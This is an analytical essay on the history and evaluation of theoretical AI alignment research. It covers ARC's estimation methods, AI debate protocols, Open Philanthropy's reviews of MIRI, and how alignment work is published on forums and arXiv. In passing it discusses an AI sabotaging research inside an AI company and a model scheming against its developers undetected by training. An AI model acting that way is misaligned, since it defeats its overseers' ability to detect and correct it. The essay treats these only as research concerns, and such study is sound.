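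ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network, there is a method that reasons from the network's structure and is at least as accurate as sampling given the same computing time. The method may use a short explanation of the particular network. The first version allowed this explanation to contain the answer, so ARC revised the principle to require good answers on average over many randomly chosen questions. The method must also be "mechanistic", a term that still has no formal definition. The working rule is that the method must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

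ARC first tried to estimate the chance of rare outputs from language models. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling, but the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights. The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which was partly funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. An MLP is a basic neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

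Their method, which comes from an appendix to the 2022 paper, summarises each layer's activity by its averages, its pairwise correlations and sometimes correlations among larger groups, then uses the weights to calculate the next layer's summary. For a network with n neurons per layer and a typical error of ε, they prove that the running time grows like n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions at the neurons and a sufficiently small ε.

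In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. On rare events, the method's typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than those sampling could usefully estimate with similar computing power. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

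Random networks haven't learned anything, so the harder task is to explain the structure that training adds. In the 2026 status report *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher says the centre doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC planned to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reason, as with the burglar's camera. It has mostly set that plan aside because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, so ELK remains open.

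Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 post on becoming ARC's director again, that the agenda depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and says that if ARC is going to fail, it may well know within six to twelve months.

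David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised a more specific difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). A model that schemes against its developers may do so in ways that don't affect its performance in training. An explanation must include the scheming but leave out the many other features that also don't affect performance, and Matolcsi couldn't see how it could do both. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC's answers had become clearer and bolder, though perhaps no more comforting.

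### Why the debate work built up

The debate papers look more cumulative than most of agent foundations, possibly because complexity theory supplied their terms. With those terms, Barnes and Christiano could state how much debate would lose if the debaters had limited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues could name the assumption they were removing. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites the 2018, 2023 and 2025 papers alongside complexity theory results from 1977 and 1991. However, the problem that prompted the 2025 protocol became pressing through people's arguments about physics, which the 2018 theorem could not have produced.

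ARC is a useful comparison because Christiano worked on both debate and heuristic arguments. The 2022 paper is heavily mathematical, but its criteria were partly informal, and by ARC's own account its theoretical progress sped up in 2025 once it had a definite standard to meet. This suggests mathematical language helps less than having a test whose result people can agree on. Program games had such a test in equilibrium, which functional decision theory lacked.

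The debate researchers also worked closely together. Irving co-wrote the papers of 2018, 2023 and 2025, the last two with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras. Christiano co-wrote the first paper and the 2020 report, which thanks Irving for comments. Barnes was at OpenAI when the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed her, and the three people who wrote the 2018 paper had worked there too. Working together made it easier to pass problems on, but it also makes the reuse weaker evidence than reuse by strangers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modeled the 2018 proposal separately, but the later repairs came from the original group. Collaboration can't be the whole explanation, since Yudkowsky and Soares also worked together for years without settling what a counterpossible means.

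ARC's recent work has more connections with outsiders. Its method extends formulas that other researchers developed for calculating how uncertainty passes through a network. John Dunbar and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote a 2025 paper on wide neural networks as a baseline for the "computational no-coincidence conjecture", which grew out of ARC's idea that surprising behaviour must have a structural explanation. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

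There is good evidence that the debate theorists chose easier questions. They replaced the human judge with an ideal program and left experiments to test whether people can follow the arguments and whether training leads to honest play. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) shows how much this approach leaves out. The sketch concerns an AI that might sabotage research inside an AI company, and it depends on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its setting can tolerate some errors. The protocol theorems mainly support the second of these claims.

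Easier questions can still be hard. The repair for obfuscated arguments took about five years and still needs the stability assumption. ARC's results are similar, with proofs for random networks but little understanding of trained ones. In both cases, researchers could say exactly how the easier problem differed from the one they cared about, so they knew which difference to try to remove next.

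## How funders and researchers have judged the progress

Funders of theoretical research have to judge it long before it is useful. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI, which had a budget of about $2 million a year. It found the work so hard to evaluate that it set up an extensive review, and Soares answered the reviewers point by point. Much of the exchange is public, so readers can see both the material the reviewers considered and their conclusions.

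### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about proof-checking software that reasons about itself.

| Work | Subject | Outside reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that reasons about its own proofs | 1 | Technically impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Approximating the answers to hard computations | 2 | Very mixed |
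| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect logic | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Probabilities that respect observed patterns | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | Both at once | None | Undecided until MIRI wrote it up |

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the first four works. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential at that stage, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then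 met for a day to compare their impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research the foundation might support. They considered the second conclusion especially tentative. They compared the total output with one to three years' work by a bright, unsupervised graduate student, and thought that a supervised student would have achieved substantially more.

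The foundation granted MIRI $500,000. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its reasons for giving anything were that its assessment might be wrong, that hardly anyone else was working on these risks full-time, and that MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time spent on the review.

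### Good work on a doubtful problem

Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper shows why progress and relevance have to be judged separately. It deals with the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a program from fully trusting proofs in its own formal system. They worked in HOL, a logic for which proof-checking software already existed. They assumed that a certain number of enormous infinite sets exist, and each extra set supports one more layer of reasoning about reasoning. A program that must go through ten rounds of checking its own updates therefore needs ten such sets.

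In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called one of the papers an important milestone, though nobody had yet tried its method on a real self-updating program. The reviewer said only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the advisers thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. They still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because they expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped.

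The advisers also agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. If they are right, the condition the advisers described is likely to be met.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that a system built on rules of thumb does not avoid the problem. If those rules approximate a method of reasoning that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work either. He thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a system whose reasoning nobody understands in a principled way, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.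 Whether he was right to be more pessimistic about alignment is still an open question. The evidence so far goes against his optimism about basic research, since AI companies built their most capable systems with deep learning, and nothing suggests that agent foundations diverted them.

### Whether the five works were representative

The verdict on progress is well supported only if these works were a fair sample of what MIRI could do. The sample was skewed, partly by design. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano, one of the judges, might have worked on. All five works belonged to what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* lists as one of three kinds of alignment research, alongside value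 specification and error tolerance. The sample therefore contained nothing on corrigibility.

The foundation also left out the grain-of-truth theorem, which MIRI had submitted, because it decided that the theorem did not meet its other criteria. Soares wrote afterwards that if he had been choosing the most technically impressive work, he might have sent that theorem and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem instead of the papers on inductive coherence and online learning. Those two theorems would have made a better case for cumulative progress, because the grain-of-truth theorem solved a problem that economists had raised in 1993 and Critch's made FairBot computable. However, MIRI had few papers to choose from, since it had released only ten directly related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

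The papers on inductive coherence and online learning were in the sample because of how they fitted together. "Inductive Coherence" describes a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The online learning paper describes a way to pick up patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. Soares agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling by itself. MIRI was interested because the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. The outside reviewers therefore judged the two papers without seeing the work that combined them.

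One critic, who had complained about MIRI's lack of tangible results for more than four years, was unimpressed by this explanation. Donors already doubted the technical quality of MIRI's papers, so he thought it should obviously have sent the best ones by academic standards. That is a fair criticism of MIRI's judgement in 2016, but it also implies that the sample understated what MIRI's researchers had achieved.

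### What the reviewers could judge

Several reviewers doubted their own competence. In Open Philanthropy's collection, both advisers who assessed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. The adviser who assessed "Inductive Coherence" thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result. An outside reviewer of that paper wrote that MIRI's researchers were clever but had "no real computer science sensibilities", a judgment based partly on two or three other papers that the reviewer had not read carefully.

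The outside reviewers also found faults. One concluded that the proof of the main theorem in the online learning paper did not establish the result. The argument treated certain random quantities as fixed and relied on a property that the paper never proved. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax" and reported that Jessica Taylor had published clarifications. Close collaborators may fail to provide this kind of check, and MIRI got it only because a funder paid for it.

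The same reviewer asked why the paper had not used a simpler standard method, which averages several forecasters' predictions, giving more weight to those with better records. Soares pointed out that the paper includes an example designed to make this method fail. The reviewer was right about the gaps in the proof but seems to have missed why the problem needed an unusual method. A longer exchange between reviewer and author would have cleared this up quickly.

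The advisers were better placed than the professors to judge relevance, which required a different kind of knowledge. According to Open Philanthropy, Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The foundation thought he might understand the problem more deeply, which was one reason to treat its own verdict as uncertain. Dewey had more time than anyone, but when he summarised what he had learned halfway through, Soares found many misunderstandings. Soares blamed himself for not having checked sooner, but his critic wrote that if MIRI could not explain itself to Dewey in 100 hours, it looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

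Both explanations can be partly true. The misunderstandings weaken the verdict on relevance, because Dewey may have been assessing arguments that MIRI did not hold. They also count against MIRI on the test of outside use, because people can't build on ideas that a sympathetic expert struggles to understand even when talking with the author.

### Impressive theorems and progress

The graduate-student comparison depends on hard, polished results being a good measure of progress. Yudkowsky had rejected that idea before the reviews, in an email that Soares reproduced. He argued that techniques good enough for a real AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that". He saw a complicated proof as a sign that MIRI was still groping for understanding. His example of progress was utility indifference.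 Armstrong's first version failed completely, but anyone who had seen it fail would not make the same mistake.

Some of the field's most widely used ideas are indeed simple, including the distinction between inner and outer alignment. But Yudkowsky's standard is hard to fail. Under it, a simple result may contain a deep insight and a complicated one shows honest confusion about a difficult subject, so a sceptic could not use any paper as evidence that MIRI was making no progress. To be useful, the standard needs outside evidence that a simple idea has changed what people can do.

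A donor who knew many mathematics students at Oxford raised a milder version of the objection. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair because it seemed to measure theorems, and much of MIRI's contribution was stating problems precisely for the first time. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers also cared about this. One had asked why anyone assigning probabilities to computations should want the particular properties that "Inductive Coherence" guarantees, and had found no answer in the paper. The donor conceded that he had misread the review on this point, but he still gave MIRI more benefit of the doubt.

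The later history of logical induction partly supports each side. Two papers that the reviewers found unimpressive led to one of the most reused results in agent foundations, so the quality of the intermediate papers was a poor guide to what the work would produce. However, the reviewer also objected that the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" was extremely slow and that a decision-maker who stopped it early could not tell how far its current estimate was from the final one, and both objections apply to its successor too. MIRI had made more progress than the review suggested, but it had not moved much closer to a usable method.

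### MIRI's advance prediction

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed unless they had far more discussion with MIRI than there was time for. Soares estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would consider the online learning paper good in its own right, and a 20% chance for "Inductive Coherence". He also expected them to complain that the online learning paper ignored standard simplifications, and one of the advisers did.

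These predictions show that Soares understood his audience, but not that the audience was wrong, because MIRI had said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right about this, the disappointing reviews were also weak evidence of how much progress it had made. The foundation answered that it knew of no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having.

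Soares believed the foundation had misunderstood his warning. He meant that the papers were weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's work without a technical conversation about why they mattered. He thought the foundation had taken him to be discounting only the outside reviews, and he was surprised when it gave significant weight to its own advisers' reviews of the same papers.

### The grant of 2017

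Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but it changed its position sooner. In 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years and now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the yearly sum Open Philanthropy had refused.

The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The foundation gave this opinion so much weight because the researcher, whom it did not name, was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and had impressed at least one of its close advisers. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The review made the foundation more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely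 valuable.

Open Philanthropy had reasons for the grant besides the review, and said that it would not generally make such a grant to any laboratory on the basis of a review alone. It already valued MIRI's distinctive perspective and history in the field. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like an unusually strong endorsement. Taken together, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research. The review therefore changed its estimate of the small chance that the research would be very successful, but did not reverse its view of the most likely outcome.

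An outside critic objected to the foundation's reliance on one expert and asked to see the expert's reasoning. The foundation replied that it did not have permission to share the reasoning or name the expert. The critic thought a panel should have compared competing proposals, as public research agencies do. A defender pointed to the foundation's stated policy of making risky grants that it could not always justify fully in writing. That policy may be sensible for a funder that hopes for occasional large successes. But the favourable review of 2017 is much weaker public evidence of progress than the critical reviews of 2016, which readers can examine in detail.

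### Dewey's analysis of highly reliable agent design

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led the foundation's work on technical safety, published a fuller account of the question of relevance. He used "highly reliable agent design" to mean the attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, including work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. After more than 100 hours of conversation and drafting, he had not found a detailed argument for this work that both persuaded him and reflected MIRI's views. He fell back on a simple argument that advanced AI may reach a point where nobody can intervene, that small errors in its design could then be catastrophic, and that people who lack a satisfying theory of what they are building will make many errors.

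He accepted much of this but doubted that the theory would fit the systems people built. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms to design an AI system or fix a fault in one. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI, the closest precedent, inspired them, but nobody seemed to have applied it. Few AI researchers supported MIRI's approach, which he took as further evidence against it. He concluded that if the theory matured and there was little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI.

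He then halved this figure because he thought another approach was more promising. Developers could train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to consult people when it is unsure. The system would only need to capture human judgement well enough to avoid obviously terrible actions and keep asking. If this worked, there would be little need for MIRI's theory.

The remaining 10% was enough for Dewey to want the research to continue at about its existing scale, because he thought other funders would probably neglect it and he respected MIRI's researchers too much to dismiss their views. He was less keen to expand it, partly because other safety topics attracted more new people to the field. He observed that AI researchers had already taken up two of MIRI's other topics, corrigibility and value specification. Later work on the shutdown problem supports this observation.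 Researchers have trained models on a reward derived from a theorem about the problem, while logical induction has led to no comparable experiment.

Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. This small decision was still causing security faults decades later. He thought AI designers could make similar early mistakes, and that basic theory would help them avoid many at once. The analogy explains why foundations might matter, but it doesn't address Dewey's doubt that this particular theory would be useful for the systems people actually build.

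Dewey made one exception to his use of expert opinion. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers supported it. A very small number who had studied it seriously were positive, and he saw no good objections, so he attributed the wider lack of interest to social factors and poor communication. This reasoning looks weaker now that Schwarz and MacAskill have studied functional decision theory closely and published detailed objections to it.

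### What MIRI concluded about its own research

In 2017, MIRI began a research programme that was separate from its agent foundations work and more engineering-heavy. It kept most of the results private. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the newer programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. For the next two years, MIRI looked for better plans and continued to support both programmes on a smaller scale.

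MIRI's 2024 strategy update gave a broader and gloomier assessment. The new chief executive wrote that the field had made little progress relative to what was required, "including at MIRI". In MIRI's view, most of the field was either working on side issues or assuming away the hardest difficulties. He said MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, but promised to still fund some alignment research. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that experience in agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards.

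In August, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of the new strategy, and that he had been out of work for a little over a month. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on much as before. He planned to continue working on tiling agents, the problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had described in 2013. He now framed it more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another, including when people can justifiably trust an AI.

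### How much effort the record represents

Some of the people who did this work dispute how much can be inferred from its slow progress. In his exchange with John Wentworth about the 2021 research plan, Scott Garrabrant divided agent foundations at MIRI into three eras, which he named after Yudkowsky (2001 to 2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and himself (from 2017). Almost none of the researchers stayed from one era to the next, but he believed all three groups were trying to understand agency in general.

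Wentworth admired the work but disagreed about its target. He thought most of it had not aimed directly at a general theory, so he considered MIRI's slow progress weak evidence that such a theory was hard to find. Garrabrant suggested, as a compromise, treating MIRI's record as if it had worked on Wentworth's problem for half as long. He estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible researchers in agent foundations over the previous decade, which is about 40 person-years of work, or 20 after his discount.

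This is a small effort by the standards of an academic discipline, so the lack of a general theory does not show that none exists. Turnover among the researchers also matters, because each group had to work out what the last one had been thinking, though Garrabrant took it as a sign that different people kept being drawn to the same subject. *Embedded Agency* began this way, when Garrabrant started from MIRI's earlier work, mostly from Fallenstein's time, and tried to explain why someone would care about it.

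More recent verdicts remain divided. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraising that continued into early 2026, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", saying it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought a large research push around 2020 had been worth attempting but had produced essentially nothing. A sceptical reader had asked for a list of recent outputs and costs, and then for an account of which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. Sabien offered his impressions but no such account. Most of what he claimed for the team was that its vocabulary had spread, which does not by itself show that the team solved problems.

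Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, has defended agent foundations in more modest terms. He compared aligning advanced AI to reaching the moon starting from ancient Greek technology. He likened most current alignment research to drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and agent foundations to mathematicians amusing themselves, which would eventually lead to calculus and so help with rockets, but only after a very long time. On this view, research in agent foundations can build on earlier results but still take too long to help align advanced AI.

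### Failure or lack of time

MIRI's reasons for leaving agent foundations fit that comparison better than they fit a judgment that the research had failed. In its 2024 update, MIRI said the work was unlikely to succeed unless policy first gave researchers more time. It did not claim that the research had reached a dead end or that any particular result was mistaken. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of MIRI's researchers more than they expected and shortened their forecasts, while politicians and the public were more willing than expected to listen to warnings about extinction. Both developments made research less attractive than campaigning, regardless of how good the research was.

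MIRI stopped this research both because progress was too slow and because too little time remained. The two reasons are related, since time was short only relative to the work left to do. A team close to solving its main problems would have been worth keeping for nine more years, but MIRI did not believe it had one. Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further, concluding that people should find ways to enhance their intelligence before attempting technical alignment. For them, even a few extra decades might not have been enough. Only the lack of time explains why MIRI closed the team in 2024, since it had kept funding agent foundations through years when it already considered progress too slow.

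This only partly vindicates the 2016 review. Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's output with what a good student could produce, while MIRI compared it with what would be needed to prevent a catastrophe. A field can do well by the first standard and still do very badly by the second. They also disagreed about training systems on human judgement. Dewey thought it would probably make MIRI's theory unnecessary, whereas MIRI gave up on its own research without becoming any more hopeful about this approach.

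## Forums, technical reports and preprints

The referees who read MIRI's papers in 2016 worked for a funder, not a journal. Much theoretical alignment research is published without any peer review, by one of three routes. An institute can put a technical report on its own website, as MIRI did with its 2014 agenda. A researcher can write a post for LessWrong, a discussion site, or for the Alignment Forum, a more selective site that the same team runs. Researchers can also upload papers to arXiv, a free preprint server for mathematics, physics, computer science and related subjects.

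| Route | Who decides whether it appears | Where a reader can object |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The institute | In private, or in a separate paper or post |
| LessWrong post | The author, though moderators screen newcomers | In the comments |
| Alignment Forum post | The author if a member, otherwise a member or administrator | In the comments on either site |
| arXiv paper | Volunteer moderators | In a separate paper or post |

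None of these routes requires anyone to check a proof. Moderators at arXiv decide whether a paper belongs there, but The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the server lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks. Many works take two routes. *Embedded Agency* began as a series of forum posts in October 2018, and Demski and Garrabrant put a version on arXiv the next year.

### Why the founders chose a forum

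The Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. According to a history on the EA Forum, a related discussion site, the founders said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but they thought an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They had theorists in mind from the start, and when they asked 34 early users what they wanted to read, new theory of the kind MIRI produced ranked first, slightly ahead of machine learning research.

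In a later FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team added that posts appear immediately, many readers can rate them, and anyone can link to them. Their rule of thumb is that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is worth posting, whereas few journals would publish such a thought.

Between 50 and 100 members can post and comment on the AI Alignment Forum without review. They can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to it, so the team is very careful about whom it admits. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough, and the team usually invites someone only after several members have become excited about that person's work. Everyone else can post on LessWrong, and a member may promote their post to the forum. Since August 2021, they have also been able to submit posts to the forum directly. The team promises a decision within three days, and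 the post is open to readers and comments on LessWrong in the meantime.

The selection of members has annoyed some researchers. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher who had co-written summaries of 70 papers on interpretable machine learning complained that the moderators had refused him membership after "a long and opaque process". An administrator replied that they accept almost no applications and don't answer them individually, but consider them when they next send invitations. Anyone can read and comment on the same posts on LessWrong, so exclusion limits an outsider's visibility and standing more than their ability to object.

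Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. A post that appears on both sites has two totals, because the forum counts only the votes of members and of people whose work has been promoted there. Votes affect what other people are likely to see, but they are weak evidence that a theorem is true, since voters give no reasons and may not have followed the proof.

LessWrong also has a slower review process. Each December since 2019, users have nominated posts from the previous calendar year that still seem valuable, reviewed them, and then voted. The delay helps because by then readers know whether they have used an idea, and the author may have changed their mind. But users nominate posts they remember, so an obscure lemma with a mistake in it is unlikely to be nominated, and a reviewer who found a post useful may never have checked it for errors.

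### A mistaken theorem

An episode from 2025 shows how the forum catches errors and how few people may be looking for them. It concerns Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents. One example is a football score that two newspapers report with occasional misprints. One can make a second-hand version of this score by reading only the second newspaper and drawing a score at random, according to how probable each score is given that newspaper's report. Someone who has read the second newspaper learns nothing more about this new score from the first, because the first was not used to make it.

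The reverse is less obvious. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) claimed that someone who has read the first newspaper also learns almost nothing about the new score from the second, and gave a bound on the error. They posted the proof on 21 August. More than a month later, the post had 68 karma on LessWrong, 29 on the Alignment Forum, and two comments, one from Wentworth and one from Jeremy Gillen, who wrote that the first part felt like magic and that he was "kinda suspicious" of it.

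In mid-October, Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed the authors that they were wrong. Lorell (2025) announced this on 31 October, thanked them both, and published a new proof that measures error with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence used in the first attempt. KL divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another, and it is infinite if the stand-in gives zero probability to a possible event, however rare. JS divergence compares both distributions with their average and never exceeds one bit. If an event has a 1% chance under the true distribution and none under the stand-in, the KL error is infinite and the JS error is about 0.005 bits.

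A small KL error guarantees a small JS error, but not the reverse, so the repaired theorem can't be used in later proofs that need a small KL error. Nearly all of the pair's earlier work used KL. However, the new proof goes beyond what the old one attempted by also showing that resampling roughly preserves the other condition on a natural latent, that the newspapers are independent of each other once the score is known. By the standard adapted from Lakatos, this makes it a better repair than one that only excludes the awkward case.

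Two people found the error within about eight weeks, which is fast, and the authors corrected it prominently. But by then the post had already received much, perhaps most, of its approval. Only one outside reader had commented, and he was one of the two who later found the error. If he had dismissed his suspicion, the theorem might have stood for much longer.

The mistake about coherence theorems lasted much longer. Many people read the discussions that repeated it, but apparently very few went back to the theorems themselves. Thornley published his correction as a forum post, so he could dispute the claim quickly through the same system in which it had circulated.

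Comments can also improve conceptual arguments. The comment about what the simulation sees in MacAskill's bomb case is the sort of objection a good referee would have raised, and anyone can read it alongside the argument.

### Where the foundational work appeared

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) mapped the field by gathering posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, papers from arXiv, and other material, including MIRI's website and reports that existed only as PDF files. Kirchner and colleagues thought researchers had spread their ideas across different media for speed, and that this had made the field hard for newcomers to survey.

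To identify subfields of alignment research, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar articles received similar lists. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Articles in the alignment foundations cluster, which includes deconfusion and most of the theory in agent foundations, appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues later reused the five clusters in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024).

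The finding needs some caution because counting articles favours a forum, where a few paragraphs posted in an afternoon count as much as a long paper such as *Logical Induction*. The method also compares wording, and forum posts have their own style, so the "foundations" cluster may partly reflect that style rather than a shared subject. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, the forum version of the study, six researchers have more than 60 articles each. A cluster can therefore look like a subfield when it is largely the work of a few prolific people.

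*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) provides a newer and larger count, but it is less informative about theory. Its compiler, a former quantitative trader, began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had an AI model read the ones it confidently classified as AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, most of which he thinks are not substantive. He also warns that the method underrepresents blog posts and anything not on arXiv. When commenters asked for LessWrong posts, he said he hadn't yet found a good systematic way to collect them. The count therefore can't show whether foundational work has moved away from the forums since 2022.

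### Speed and memory

Fast publication helps most with closing problems. Christiano's counterexamples to some proposals for eliciting latent knowledge came within three weeks, probably before a journal's first referee would have finished reading. Stating a problem in public also lets strangers attempt it. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a post from the research programme on natural latents, offers $500 for a proof that two observations always have a best possible shared variable. It specifies the acceptable error bounds in advance, so a winning proof would pass the test of closure.

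Researchers can also publish unfinished ideas on forums. Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism as a series of posts in 2020, four years before Kosoy's paper on regret bounds for multi-armed bandits, so other people could learn the theory and build on it in the meantime. But rough ideas and settled results look much the same in a post, and readers who build on one have to judge for themselves which it is.

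The forums are much less useful as a record of past work. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) said that the field had "nearly no ratchet" and no common knowledge of what people had abandoned or renamed, or why. An objection may be in one thread, the reply in another, and the author's change of mind in a comment on something else. For example, Garrabrant's account of the main obstacles to using logical induction for decisions is in a separate post from 2017. Someone who reads only the 2016 paper will not learn of it, and may spend months running into the same obstacles.

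Poor citation habits also make reuse hard to measure. The compiler of the 2026 database missed two interpretability papers because hardly anyone had cited their arXiv copies, although a former colleague of the authors considered the web versions worth including. Counting citations would understate the influence of such papers, and would understate that of forum posts even more, since many have no formal version to cite.

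Priority is a related problem. A post's public date can prove when its author had the idea, but researchers who have never heard of the site are unlikely to credit the author. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in LessWrong posts in 2009, and later MIRI papers credit him because their authors also read LessWrong. An academic who rediscovered the theory might find no obvious paper to cite. Dai would then lose credit, and the field would suffer too, because two groups would be developing the same idea without checking each other's work.

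Free access alone doesn't ensure that people outside the field will use forum research. The forum's FAQ long recommended four introductory series to beginners, listing *Embedded Agency* first. One reader who followed this advice in late 2021 found the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* confusing as an introduction and didn't realise that there was anything important to read beyond the four series. A later commenter complained that the list had nothing on interpretability. A logician from outside the field faces the same difficulty and has less reason to keep reading.

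### Tighter rules at arXiv

Theorists who want outside readers usually put their papers on arXiv, where academics will look for them, but this has become harder for some kinds of work. In *Attention Authors* (31 October 2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and blamed generative AI for adding to the number. Moderators complained that many were little more than annotated bibliographies.

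arXiv's rule on review and position papers isn't formally new, since these were never on its list of accepted types and moderators had let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, so a paper like *Logical Induction*, with a definition and many proofs, can go up as before. Conceptual work faces more difficulty. *Embedded Agency* reorganises known problems and proves nothing new, so a moderator might now reasonably call it a review or a position paper. A survey of open problems or an argument that a research programme rests on a mistake could be classified the same way. Most writing of these kinds already appears on the forums, and the rule gives researchers another reason to keep posting it there.

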